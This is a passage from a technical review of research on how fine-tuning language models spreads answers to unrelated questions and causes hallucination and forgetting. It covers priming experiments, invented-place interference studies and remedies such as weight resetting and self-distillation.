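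The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes such over-refusal partly to conflicting labels. Two questions may have similar internal representations even though one is labeled with its original answer and the other with "I don't know". Under the one-step formula, training on either question pushes the model's reply to the other in the wrong direction.

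*GRAIT* (2025) uses gradients to estimate how much each candidate "I don't know" example would improve the model's refusals, then keeps the most influential ones for training. It assumes that gradients can show which refusals will spread, but it does not test why models guess.

### Whether gradient coupling could produce a default guess

Ren and Sutherland's experiment showed the answer to one question becoming more probable as a response to another. Under the blind-guess account, a whole distribution of answers spreads to other questions, even ones on unrelated topics. The model could give the same kind of answer to a question about *The Salt Road* and one about an obscure footballer because it knows little about either.

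A kernel account could contain this effect if unfamiliar questions have something in common inside the model. This is an inference, because *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* does not measure gradients. Suppose again that only a linear last layer changes, and that every unfamiliar question has a feature vector of length 1 made up of a shared part and an individual part:

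$$\phi_i = a\,u + r_i$$

All unfamiliar questions share the direction $u$, which is absent from familiar ones. The individual parts $r_i$ are perpendicular to $u$ and to one another. The coupling is therefore $a^2$ between any two unfamiliar questions and zero between an unfamiliar question and a familiar one.

Now take a training step on the average loss over $N$ unfamiliar examples, and suppose the model currently gives them all the same prediction $p$. The logits for a new unfamiliar question change by

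$$\Delta z = \eta\, a^2\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(e_{y_i} - p\right) = \eta\, a^2\,(q - p)$$

where $q$ is again the mix of target answers. The push on the new question disappears only when $p = q$, which is exactly the blind guess.

If half the targets are B and half are C, the coupling is 0.5 and the step size is 1, the probability of B on the new question rises from 25% to 28.1% after one step. It reaches about 41% after ten steps and continues towards 50%. Each training question also gets an extra push towards its own answer, but this push is weaker by a factor of $N$, so with thousands of examples it has little effect at first. The model would learn the common replies long before the individual answers, and Gekhman's models did learn unknown answers late.

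Language models seem to have internal features that mark unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in the representations of Gemma 2 base models that respond to names the model does not know, whether they belong to basketball players, films, songs or cities. Strengthening one of these directions in the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it refuse almost every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the directions came from the base model, a shared marker of unfamiliarity existed before chat training, as the kernel account requires.

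Cheang and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaMA-3-8B. In a late layer, prompts that drew unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for prompts that drew correct answers or associated errors. But they suggest that this similarity comes largely from the prompts' shared wording, because the model adds little information about the subject. If so, the questions may be linked more by their wording than by a general signal of unfamiliarity. That would also explain why a model guesses a city when the question asks for a birthplace.

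Similar representations do not guarantee strong coupling, because the kernel depends on gradients throughout the network. A direct test would compare the kernel for two unfamiliar questions on different topics with the kernel for a familiar and an unfamiliar question on the same topic. If the kernel account is right, the two unfamiliar questions should be strongly coupled despite their different topics. Kaplan and colleagues tested learned guessing against interference using invented place names, but they measured errors on known facts.

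### False asides in rewarded reasoning

A model can also learn false answers from its own writing. Anirudh Atmakuru and Tanya Goyal studied this in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, using reinforcement learning rather than SFT. The model writes several replies to each question, each with reasoning and a final answer, and only the final answer determines the reward. In their illustration, a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". Because the answer is right, training raises the probability of the whole reply, including the sentence about Arizona.

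The one-step formula needs only a small change to describe this. In a simple version of the method, the push on each token is the same as in SFT, multiplied by the reply's advantage, which measures how far its reward exceeds the average for that question. A reply with an above-average reward therefore acts like an SFT example that the model wrote, and any false sentences in it become training targets too.

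Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. The QuALITY questions are about stories and articles that the models had already been trained on. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false claims from replies that gave the correct answer, and turned each claim into a multiple-choice question with the claim as one of four options. The Everest claim, for instance, would become a question about where Mount Everest is. The memorisation score is the average rate at which later versions of the model chose the false claim, minus the rate just before the model trained on it. The table gives the average scores over the six models in percentage points.

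| Source of the false claims | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a correct final answer, used in training | 5.66 | 4.01 |
| Replies to held-out questions, never used in training | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| Replies with a wrong final answer, used in training | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Across both datasets, recall of the rewarded claims rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for claims from held-out questions. The increase was therefore not just a general rise in recall of false claims during training. But the model never trained on the held-out questions, so their claims differ from the rewarded claims in more than the reward. Replies with wrong final answers are a better control in this respect because they came from training questions. Their claims generally stayed about as likely as before or became less likely, as expected if whether a claim becomes more or less likely depends on the reward.

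The increases are small compared with the starting rates. Just before training on a rewarded claim, the models already chose it 61% to 80% of the time on QuALITY and 35% to 48% on TriviaQA, where picking at random would give 25%. Much of the effect may therefore come from strengthening false beliefs the models already held.

Retracting a claim made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted claims differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. This makes sense because a retraction comes after the false sentence, so it doesn't reduce how much training raises the probability of that sentence's words. A manual check found the labels correct for 87% of the claims marked as retracted and 91% of the others, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

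The effect was strongest on hard questions, and the way this method calculates the advantage offers a possible reason. If $k$ of eight replies are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the usual formula, which divides by the standard deviation, gives each correct reply an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{8-k}{k}}$$

A lone correct reply has an advantage of about 2.65, compared with about 0.38 for each of seven correct replies. Training therefore reinforces any false claim in the lone reply about seven times as strongly. Atmakuru and Goyal suggested this explanation but did not test it separately. Hard questions may also involve subjects the model knows less about, which could make its answers easier to change.

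To measure abstention, they replaced one of the other options with "None of the above". After training on the rewarded claims, the models chose this option 7.23 points less often on average. For claims from held-out questions, there was no consistent change. The models became less cautious about the claims they had trained on, but not clearly more willing to guess in general. The result is therefore closer to answer reuse than to a default guess, since a false statement from the reply to one question becomes the answer to another about the same subject.

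A multiple-choice question shows the model the false claim, so choosing it is easier than producing it unprompted. The options can also lack the true answer. A manual check of 200 questions from each dataset found the true answer among the options for only 39 TriviaQA questions and no QuALITY questions. On those 39, the models chose the true answer 27 times before one pass through the data and 15 times after it, while their choices of the false claim rose from 8 to 14. This small sample suggests that models can come to choose false claims more often even when the true answer is available.

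Atmakuru and Goyal also tracked the log-probability of each false claim as a reply to its question, without showing the model any answer options. It rose sharply after the model trained on the claim and stayed higher, while claims from held-out questions showed no comparable rise. This supports the multiple-choice results, but they did not measure how often the models give these claims in free-form answers.

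## One inserted text whose key word turns up in unrelated sentences

Ren and Sutherland scored trained answers only after prompts that were also in the training data, which left open whether a trained answer also becomes more probable after a prompt the model has never seen. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with single words in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). They trained a model on one short text, gave it the openings of new sentences, and measured how much more probable a word from the text had become as the next word. They call this effect priming, a psychology term for how exposure to one thing influences a person's response to the next. Priming was stronger when the model had assigned the word a low probability in its text before training, so measuring that probability in advance could predict how much a text would affect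 other sentences.

### A word trained in one text and tested in others

Their dataset, Outlandish, contains 1,320 short texts generated with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text ends with one of twelve key words, three for each of four themes: colours (mauve, vermilion and purple), places, jobs and foods. Each key word has 110 texts in eleven styles, from true facts to stories with their words in random order. One factual text ends with the statement that most US states require a bachelor's degree to become a teacher. A more fanciful one claims that cold air builds up in the centre of hurricanes, and ends by naming vermilion as the colour of joy.

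The researchers trained the model on each text in a separate run, so that no text could affect the results for another. During training on ordinary data, the text replaced one of the eight examples used for each weight update. It did so for 20 updates when the ordinary data came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, and for 40 when it came from Wikipedia. The researchers ran all 1,320 texts under ten conditions, for a total of 13,200 runs. The models were PaLM 2 in two sizes, a version of PaLM 2 that had already been instruction-tuned (FLAN), Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion.

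Two scores compare the probability $P$ of the key word $w$ before and after training:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid t)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid t)}\right], \qquad S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid c)}$$

Here $c$ is the part of the trained text before the key word, and $t$ is a test opening on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The priming score averages the change in the key word's probability over many such openings. A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 100 means the word became a hundred times as probable on average. The memorisation score measures the same change in the trained text.

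After training on the hurricane text, PaLM 2 used "vermilion" to describe human skin, sand and polluted water. In one reply, it described the water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". For some prompts, "vermilion" replaced an answer to which the model had previously given a high probability.

A word can become much more probable and still rarely appear, so Sun and colleagues also had PaLM 2 continue the test openings for ten tokens and counted how often the key word appeared. The counts rose along with the probabilities. Ren and Sutherland did not run this check, so the vermilion result is better evidence that a trained answer can appear in replies where it does not belong.

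A key word turning up in an unrelated sentence is still quite different from a false answer to a factual question. Sand comes in many colours, so a model may be quite unsure how to continue a sentence about it, whereas a well-trained model gives the name of *Aida*'s one composer a large margin over other names. The score also counts only the exact key word, so it would miss a model that started to describe sand as scarlet.

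### Surprise before training and priming afterwards

To find out whether priming is predictable, Sun and colleagues took eight measurements of each text before training and correlated each one with the logarithm of the priming score. Some measurements described the text alone, such as its length and readability, while others depended on the model, such as its loss on the whole text and the probability it gave to the key word. The key word's probability had the strongest average correlation with later priming, with less probable words producing stronger priming. Comparing ranks gave very similar results.

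Texts caused priming if their key word had a probability below about 0.001 before training, and very little if it was higher. This threshold held for different key words, in both sizes of PaLM 2, and in Gemma and Llama.

How often the key word turns up in unrelated sentences depends on how surprising the word is to the model, not on whether the text is true. A sentence can end in a probable or an improbable word whether it is true or false. The model's loss on the whole text was a weaker predictor, so it also matters where in the text the surprising words are.

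This makes the key word's probability a finer measure than the labels "known" and "unknown". It also takes much less compute than SliCK, because it requires only a single pass through the text. But ordinary fine-tuning data has no marked key words, so a developer would have to decide which of the many improbable words in a long answer to worry about.

Because the priming score is a ratio, part of its relation to surprise could be due to arithmetic. A rare word like "vermilion" has a low probability in most texts and after most test openings, so its probability has more room to multiply than that of "purple". A comparison across key words could therefore show a relation even if surprise had no effect. But the relation also appears within single key words, where the ratio does not explain it. All 110 vermilion texts, for example, share the same starting model and test openings, so their priming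 scores have the same denominator.

The memorisation score lacks this protection because its denominator is the same probability used as the predictor. A word that starts at 0.1 can become at most ten times as probable, while one that starts at 0.00001 can become up to 100,000 times as probable.

A developer can use the key word's probability to rank training texts by how much priming they cause, averaged over the test openings, but not to predict which questions will go wrong. The probability gives the same forecast for the opening about sand as for the one about polluted water. Predicting which of the two changes more would require a measure of how each opening relates to the trained text.

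### How much training it takes

Facts normally appear much less often in fine-tuning than this text did, at an eighth of every batch for 20 updates in a row. So the researchers also tried showing PaLM 2 the text less often, with gaps of up to 50 updates between presentations. The relation between surprise and priming held at every spacing. When the text appeared once every 20 updates, or once in 160 training examples, the relation was already clear after three presentations, although this does not by itself mean that the model often wrote the word.

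In another test, the researchers inserted two texts with different themes during the same run. Each caused about as much priming as it did alone. This suggests that such effects can coexist, but two texts on separate themes are an easy case. A real fine-tuning set has thousands of answers, and many of them are competing completions for the same kind of sentence.

The researchers also placed the text in the model's prompt instead of training on it. They told the model that the story was true and had many strange consequences, which should have made it more likely to apply the story widely. But the relation between surprise and priming was much weaker than after training, though still somewhat visible for a few key words, such as "electrician". Having a surprising word in the prompt therefore does not explain most of the relation, which seems to depend on changes to the weights.

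### Spread within a theme and across themes

Priming was much weaker when the test openings came from a different theme. A model trained on a text containing "vermilion" became only slightly more likely to produce the word in sentences about countries or jobs. A limit on how far the score could rise does not explain this, because a colour is very improbable where a sentence calls for a country, so its probability had more room to multiply there.

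The small effect across themes fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that answers became more probable even after unrelated prompts. The much larger effect within a theme fits the idea that training on one prompt affects similar prompts more. But openings on the same theme resemble the trained text in several ways. The hurricane text ends with "the color vermilion", and the test openings also contain the word "color" and call for the same kind of word next.

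Dang and colleagues found that errors spread more through shared words than through shared meaning, so the repeated word "color" could account for much of the difference between themes. Openings that call for a colour without using the word, such as "The sky at noon looks", would help to separate the effect of the word from the effect of meaning. The four broad themes also measure similarity only coarsely. Kaplan and colleagues used invented place names to study similarity between subjects more closely.

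### Why a more surprising word might spread further

In the one-step formula, a more surprising target has a larger residual, but the difference is far too small to explain a large difference in priming. The push on the key word's logit is 0.999 for a word that starts at a probability of 0.001 and 0.99999 for one that starts at 0.00001, a difference of about 0.1%. Even a word that starts at 0.1 gets a push of 0.9.

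The total change over the whole run is a better candidate. A word that starts out very improbable needs a larger increase in probability before the model has learned it, and the push on it stays close to 1 for more steps. Suppose training continues until the key word has a probability of 90% in its own text. The necessary change in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, depends heavily on the word's starting probability. Suppose also that half of this change carries over to a test opening, roughly as happened in the worked example with a cosine of 0.5.

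| Key word's starting probability | First push on its logit | Change in log-odds needed to reach 90% | Resulting rise in its odds after the test opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 9 times |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.1 | 95 times |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 13.7 | 949 times |

This calculation is an inference from the simplified model, not an experimental result. It correctly predicts that more surprising words spread further. But it predicts a smooth increase, with a ninefold rise even for a word whose starting probability is 0.1, whereas Sun and colleagues saw very little priming above 0.001. It also assumes that every text is equally well learned and equally coupled to the test openings. The total change might therefore explain the trend, but not the threshold.

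Sun and colleagues tested one consequence of the same explanation. If learning the word in its own text makes it more probable elsewhere, texts whose memorisation rose more should also show a larger rise in priming. Over the first five updates, this was true in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, although both of those models showed the relation between surprise and priming.

FLAN and PaLM 2 have the same architecture, but the link between memorisation and priming differed significantly between them. FLAN's earlier instruction tuning may therefore have changed how learning one text affects other sentences.

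The failure in Llama and Gemma is evidence against the total-change explanation but doesn't rule it out. Five updates are only a quarter of the shortest main run, and the test used four of the twelve key words. The coupling's strength could also vary more from text to text in these two models, which would hide the link. Sun and colleagues say the mechanism "still eludes us".

An earlier experiment suggests that surprise is not enough on its own. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted five invented paragraphs, each in 200 wordings, while fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter PaLM. One paragraph claimed that mammals appeared 79 million years ago. Afterwards, the model also used 79 for how fast mammals run, how far they travelled and how much DNA they have.

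The researchers then trained on two other versions of each paragraph with the same key words. A sensible version, in which the words fitted their context, caused significantly less priming, as expected from the later results. A version with all the words in random order also caused less, even though its key words must have been very hard to predict. A plausible but untested explanation, in terms of the one-step formula, is that a scrambled paragraph produces large residuals but has weak gradient coupling to normal sentences. The comparison used only three test openings.

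### Rewriting the text to make the word less surprising

A correlation between surprise and priming could arise because surprising texts differ from others in style or content. Sun and colleagues therefore changed how surprising a text was while trying to keep its content the same. They had Gemini rewrite the text so that closely related words came before the key word, a method they call "stepping stones". One original text says that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange and then gives "vermilion" as the more accurate term, which makes the word much easier to predict.

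The rewriting lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the key word in the original text. Some priming can remain after a reduction of this size. For example, if a word had become ten times as probable, halving the score would leave it five times as probable.

The researchers chose the four texts that primed most strongly for each key word, 48 in all, though their appendix indicates that this experiment covered only four key words, which would make 16. Because they selected the most extreme cases, some of these texts probably scored high partly by chance and would score lower in any repeat. The researchers also tested two other kinds of rewriting. One reworded the text and shuffled its sentences, and the other spelled out what would follow if the text were true. Both reduced priming less than the stepping stones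 did, so neither chance nor rewording alone is likely to explain the whole effect.

These comparisons still do not isolate the effect of surprise, because the rewriting also changed the words leading up to "vermilion". The original banana text ends in "color of a ripe banana is vermilion", which closely matches a test opening such as "The color of polluted water is". The stepping-stone version ends in "more accurately described as vermilion", which matches it much less. This difference may partly explain why the rewriting reduced priming. A cleaner test would put the helpful explanation in an earlier sentence and leave the final clause unchanged.

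An advantage for developers is that the method changes only the data. However, it needs a second model to do the rewriting, and someone must check that the new text still makes the same claim. It also suits explanations better than bare facts. A related word can prepare the reader for "vermilion", but it is less clear what could prepare a model for "Marta Lindqvist", since few words are closely related to an unknown name.

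### Discarding the largest weight changes

Sun and colleagues found the second remedy by accident while testing how much of a weight update a model needs. When they kept only the largest 15% of the changes, PaLM 2 showed both memorisation and priming as before. When they kept only the next-largest 15%, priming fell. This led them to try cancelling the largest changes and keeping all the others, the opposite of the usual practice.

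After 20 updates, the researchers took the 8% of weights in each parameter group that had changed most, reset them to their values before training, and left the rest at their new values. The median priming score fell by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while memorisation stayed largely intact. PaLM 2's ability to predict the next word in Wikipedia did not decline either. Resetting just the 4% that had changed most reduced priming only mildly.

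These results suggest that the weights store the trained text with some redundancy. Either the largest changes or the remaining ones are enough for the model to learn the text, but the largest seem to cause most of the priming. Sun and colleagues do not know why, though they point to a possible link with differential privacy, a set of methods that limit how much a model can reveal about any one training example, in part by capping the size of its updates.

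The safe range for the size of the cut may be narrow. In the 2024 experiment, Sun and colleagues cancelled the largest 20% of the changes that came from an invented paragraph, and the model could no longer predict any of the paragraph's key words. The 20% and 8% figures come from different models and texts, so they are not directly comparable, but a developer could not assume that 8% is right for every model.

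The 2024 experiment also used pruning to try to remove the invented facts altogether. Every 500 updates, the researchers kept the largest 15% of the changes from the combined training and cancelled the rest. The invented facts almost disappeared, while the model still learned the fine-tuning task. The changes from an invented fact were nearly perpendicular to those from the task, with a cosine of about 0.003, which may be why pruning could remove the fact without much harm to the task.

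A developer can therefore discard the smaller changes to try to erase an unwanted fact, or the largest changes to try to keep a wanted fact from spreading to unrelated sentences. Both experiments inserted only one or a few texts into unrelated training. In a run meant to teach thousands of new facts, the largest changes would come from many examples at once, and discarding them might remove some of the facts along with the priming.

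## Invented place names and their similarity to real ones

Kaplan and colleagues taught models about invented places so that they could vary similarity in smaller steps than broad themes allow. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as `Loc_fcfb46ee`. Models that learned which countries the realistically named places were in forgot where many real cities are, while learning the same kind of fact about the identifiers caused little forgetting. They conclude that new facts damage old ones mainly when the model represents their subjects in similar ways.

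### Repeating the 2024 experiment on open models

The study first used open models to repeat Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, using the SliCK categories. The training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four types: the country a place is in, the capital of a country, the language of a work, and the country a work comes from. The held-out test used other HighlyKnown facts of the same four types.

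In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% after one or two epochs, as the model learned the question format. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended with 85–86% accuracy with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

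### Three explanations and their predictions

Kaplan and colleagues considered three reasons why unknown facts might do this damage.

| Explanation | How the errors arise | What it predicts for invented places |
|---|---|---|
| Learned guessing | Training on unknown answers teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows | Similar losses whatever the new places are called |
| Limited capacity | New facts displace old ones as the model runs out of room | Losses that grow with the number of new facts, whatever the places are called |
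| Interference | Changing the answer for one subject also changes it for subjects with similar representations | Large losses for name-like places and small ones for identifiers |

The researchers made the name-like places by splitting real place names into tokens and recombining them. For example, Bergamo and Pasadena became Bergadena. They discarded any result that matched a real place. They randomly assigned each invented place a real country, using each country about equally often, and every question had the form "Which country is X located in?" The number of invented places ranged from a thousand to a million. Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned all the invented places in every condition, and its accuracy on the known training facts stayed at or above 90%.

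With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 38 points from its peak. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size. Replacing the countries made little difference. With name-like places, accuracy still fell by 38 points when invented country names were used, and by 41 when random labels were used. With identifiers, it fell by 4 points in all three cases.

These results are evidence against limited capacity as the cause of the damage, since a million facts took up about as much room under either kind of name. They don't show what happens when a model is nearly full. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the million facts amounted to only about 8 million bits, because choosing one of roughly 200 countries takes about 8 bits.

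The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows that learned guessing does not explain most of the factual forgetting, but it leaves open whether training on identifiers teaches a model to guess. They tested a version of learned guessing that predicts errors on facts the model has already learned. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* describes blind guessing on unfamiliar questions, and Milan is a familiar city. A model could have learned from the identifiers to name a country for any unfamiliar place and still answer correctly about Milan. To test this, the researchers would have had to ask about other unfamiliar places after training.

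### Four grades of similarity

The name-like names and the identifiers could differ in many ways, so Kaplan and colleagues added two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like name with tokens from the identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind.

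| Kind of name | Average cosine similarity to real cities before training | Loss on held-out places, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises with each step up in similarity. The cosines in the table come from the last layer, but the four kinds fall in the same order at every layer past the earliest ones, so the result does not depend on using the last layer. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell real cities from things that are not places. It assigned the name-like names an average probability of 71% of being cities and the identifiers 29%, with the other two kinds in between. This measure is less dependable, because it gave a clean order only in the last few layers, and when the researchers repeated it on two smaller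 samples, the order appeared in only one.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a measurement made before training can predict where damage will occur, but it predicts only the order of four groups. The losses are averages over all the held-out places, and nobody checked whether learning about Bergadena harms answers about Bergamo, whose first token it shares, more than answers about Osaka. The experiment also covers only one type of fact and one small model.

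A simpler measure, the number of tokens a name shares with real place names, would have put the four kinds of name in the same order and predicts the result as well as the cosine does. Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap as semantic, but Bergadena has no meaning apart from what its spelling suggests. Testing names that sound like places but share no tokens with real ones would help to separate the effect of semantic similarity from that of shared tokens.

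The wording of the questions cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for every kind of name. Dang and colleagues found that errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, which is compatible with this result because the names in their tests of wording always overlapped. They made up the names of their 3,000 people by pairing first names with only 250 surnames, so the unknown people generally shared surnames with known ones. Accuracy also fell on real questions about subjects with unrelated names, but by much less. The two experiments suggest that severe damage requires overlap in both wording and names.

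### Facts in an associative memory

To explain these results, Kaplan and colleagues use a simple model of how a network stores facts. An associative memory is a matrix that returns a stored answer when multiplied by the vector for a subject. Let $k_x$ be the vector for subject $x$, called its key, and let $u_y$ be the vector for answer $y$. The memory $W$ adds up one term for each stored fact, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is its logit:

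$$W = \sum_x u_{a(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Here $a(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$. If all the keys were perpendicular and of length 1, multiplying $W$ by the key for Milan would remove every term except Milan's own and leave the vector for Italy. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular keys, but a memory can also use nearly perpendicular ones. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that with such keys, the number of facts a linear memory can hold grows roughly with $d^2$. The proof requires every subject to have a different answer. When many subjects share an answer, as cities in the same country do, the capacity may be as low as $d$.

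The price of keys that are not quite perpendicular is that a change for one subject leaks into others. Suppose the model takes a training step of size $\eta$ on a new place $n$ with the answer $a_n$, and only $W$ changes. The gradient of the usual loss gives

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_n} - \bar{u}_n)\,k_n^\top, \qquad \bar{u}_n = \sum_y p_y(x_n)\,u_y$$

where $\bar{u}_n$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current prediction. Multiplying this change by the key of a held-out place $h$ gives the change in its scores:

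$$\Delta s_y(x_h) = \eta\;\big[u_y^\top (u_{a_n} - \bar{u}_n)\big]\;\big[k_n^\top k_h\big]$$

The first bracketed expression depends only on the answers and on how surprising the new fact is. The second is the overlap between the two subjects. If this overlap is zero, the held-out scores do not change.

This is the one-step formula for a linear layer. The gradient of $s_y(x)$ with respect to $W$ is $u_y k_x^\top$, so the kernel entry that couples answer $y$ for the held-out place to answer $v$ for the new one is

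$$\mathcal{K}_{y,v}(x_h, x_n) = (u_y^\top u_v)\,(k_h^\top k_n)$$

Multiplying this table by the residual and the negative step size gives the change in scores. In the earlier worked example, the answer vectors were perpendicular, so the kernel reduced to the overlap of the two prompts. When answer vectors are not perpendicular, training the model to answer Greece for one place can also raise the score of Cyprus for another.

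Suppose that before training, the model assigns Bergadena a 60% probability of being in Italy, 38% of being in Spain and 2% of being in Greece, and that the answer vectors are perpendicular. If the training target is Greece and the step size is 1, the push is 0.98 on Greece and −0.60 on Italy. If Milan has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena, Italy's lead over Greece for Milan shrinks by 0.7 × 1.58, or about 1.1. With an overlap of 0.1, it shrinks by about 0.16. If the lead was 1, only the larger overlap changes the model's answer for Milan to Greece. If the lead was 3, the answer stays Italy with either overlap.

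This lead is the stored fact's margin, $m_h$. For many new facts, Kaplan and colleagues add up the separate effects, treat the answer vectors as random, and arrive at an approximate law:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \big(k_j^\top k_h\big)^2$$

The sum $S_h$ runs over all the new facts, and $g$ is some decreasing function. A fact is more likely to be lost if its margin is small, if the new subjects overlap with its own, or if there are more new subjects. The last part of the derivation assumes that the sum of many small effects follows a bell curve, so Kaplan and colleagues use the law only to say which facts are at greater risk.

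The prediction about margins fits their other results. They did not measure margins directly, but a MaybeKnown fact presumably has a smaller margin than a HighlyKnown one. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the mixture of known and unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and 13 on HighlyKnown ones. WeaklyKnown facts did not follow the pattern. Accuracy on these was about 16% before training, about 14% after training on the mixture, and below 5% after training only on HighlyKnown facts. Something other than interference from unknown facts must have caused the loss after HighlyKnown-only training.

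### Where the formula and the experiment part ways

The law cannot predict the size of the damage from the cosines in the table. $S_h$ is roughly 10,000 × 0.71², or about 5,000, for 10,000 name-like places, and roughly 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million identifiers. By this measure the identifiers should do far more harm, but they caused a loss of 4 points, compared with 10 for the name-like places.

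The way the researchers assigned countries offers a likely explanation. An identifier and a city may be similar partly because of something all names share inside the model. Through this shared part, training on a place in Greece pushes the answers for every city towards Greece, and training on a place in Peru pushes them towards Peru. Because the countries were about equally common, these pushes would largely cancel, just as the push in the blind-guess model disappeared once the prediction matched the mix of answers. Only the remaining similarity, which differs from city to city, would cause lasting errors. The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer, so it leaves no room for pushes to cancel.

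Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not meet that condition. It also violates a second condition, that no held-out question shares its answer with a training question. They argue that when answers repeat, the bound behind the law still rises with overlap, though with a larger constant. This is enough to support their claim, which is only about the order of groups of the same size.

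To leading order, the formula also predicts which wrong answers should appear, since on average only the answers in the new facts gain score on the held-out questions. A model that loses a fact should therefore answer with one of the trained countries, which would be answer reuse. But neither the paper nor its appendices report what the wrong answers were. In the runs with real countries, the wrong answers would reveal little, because nearly every country is a trained answer. They would be much more informative in the runs that replaced countries with random labels. If a model trained on those labels placed Milan in one of them, the label could only have come from fine-tuning, whereas if it placed Milan in Spain, the error would not be answer reuse. The name-like places caused a 41-point drop in that condition, so there must have been plenty of wrong answers to examine.

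### How the representations of real cities moved

The formula treats the keys as fixed, but fine-tuning also changes the layers that compute them. To measure how far the keys moved in runs with 10,000 invented places, Kaplan and colleagues compared each held-out place's middle-layer representation before and after training, using one minus the cosine similarity as the distance.

In every run, the distance reached about 5% within the first epoch, while the model was learning the question format. It stayed there with identifiers but kept rising to about 11% with name-like places, while the model forgot real places. Distances between the real places also changed, so these places did not all shift together. The average cosine between real and invented places fell by about 0.09, which shows that the real places did not move towards the new names and suggests that the model was separating the two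 groups.

This result supports interference in a broad sense, because the extra movement occurred only when the names overlapped. The result fits the formula less well. If the representations of real cities move this much, some of the forgetting may happen because the model looks up Milan with an altered key, rather than because training changed what the memory stores under the old key.

Two further measurements are harder to interpret. For an invented place and a real one in the same country, the new model's ranking of possible answers for the invented place came to resemble the original model's ranking for the real one. But the share of likely answers that the two places had in common fell from about 45% to 17%. Kaplan and colleagues take both the convergence and the divergence as signs of interference, but neither result gives much support to an explanation that fits both. The convergence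 may also simply result from learning the new fact, since the two places have the same correct answer.

### Self-distillation

If interference causes the forgetting, a method that limits it should let a model learn new facts at a lower cost. Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and kept a frozen copy, the teacher. They then trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

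$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}$$

where $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the model's predicted probabilities on the training examples differ from the teacher's.

The table compares this with other methods on the original mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Elastic weight consolidation most heavily penalises changes to the weights that seem to matter most for old knowledge.

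| Training method | Unknown facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Weight decay | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| LoRA | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |

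Self-distillation kept most of the known facts and still taught the model nearly all the new ones. The methods that restrict the weights helped much less. A stronger version of elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. Awasthi and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect weight restrictions to help less, since keeping the weights close to their starting values does not prevent spillover.

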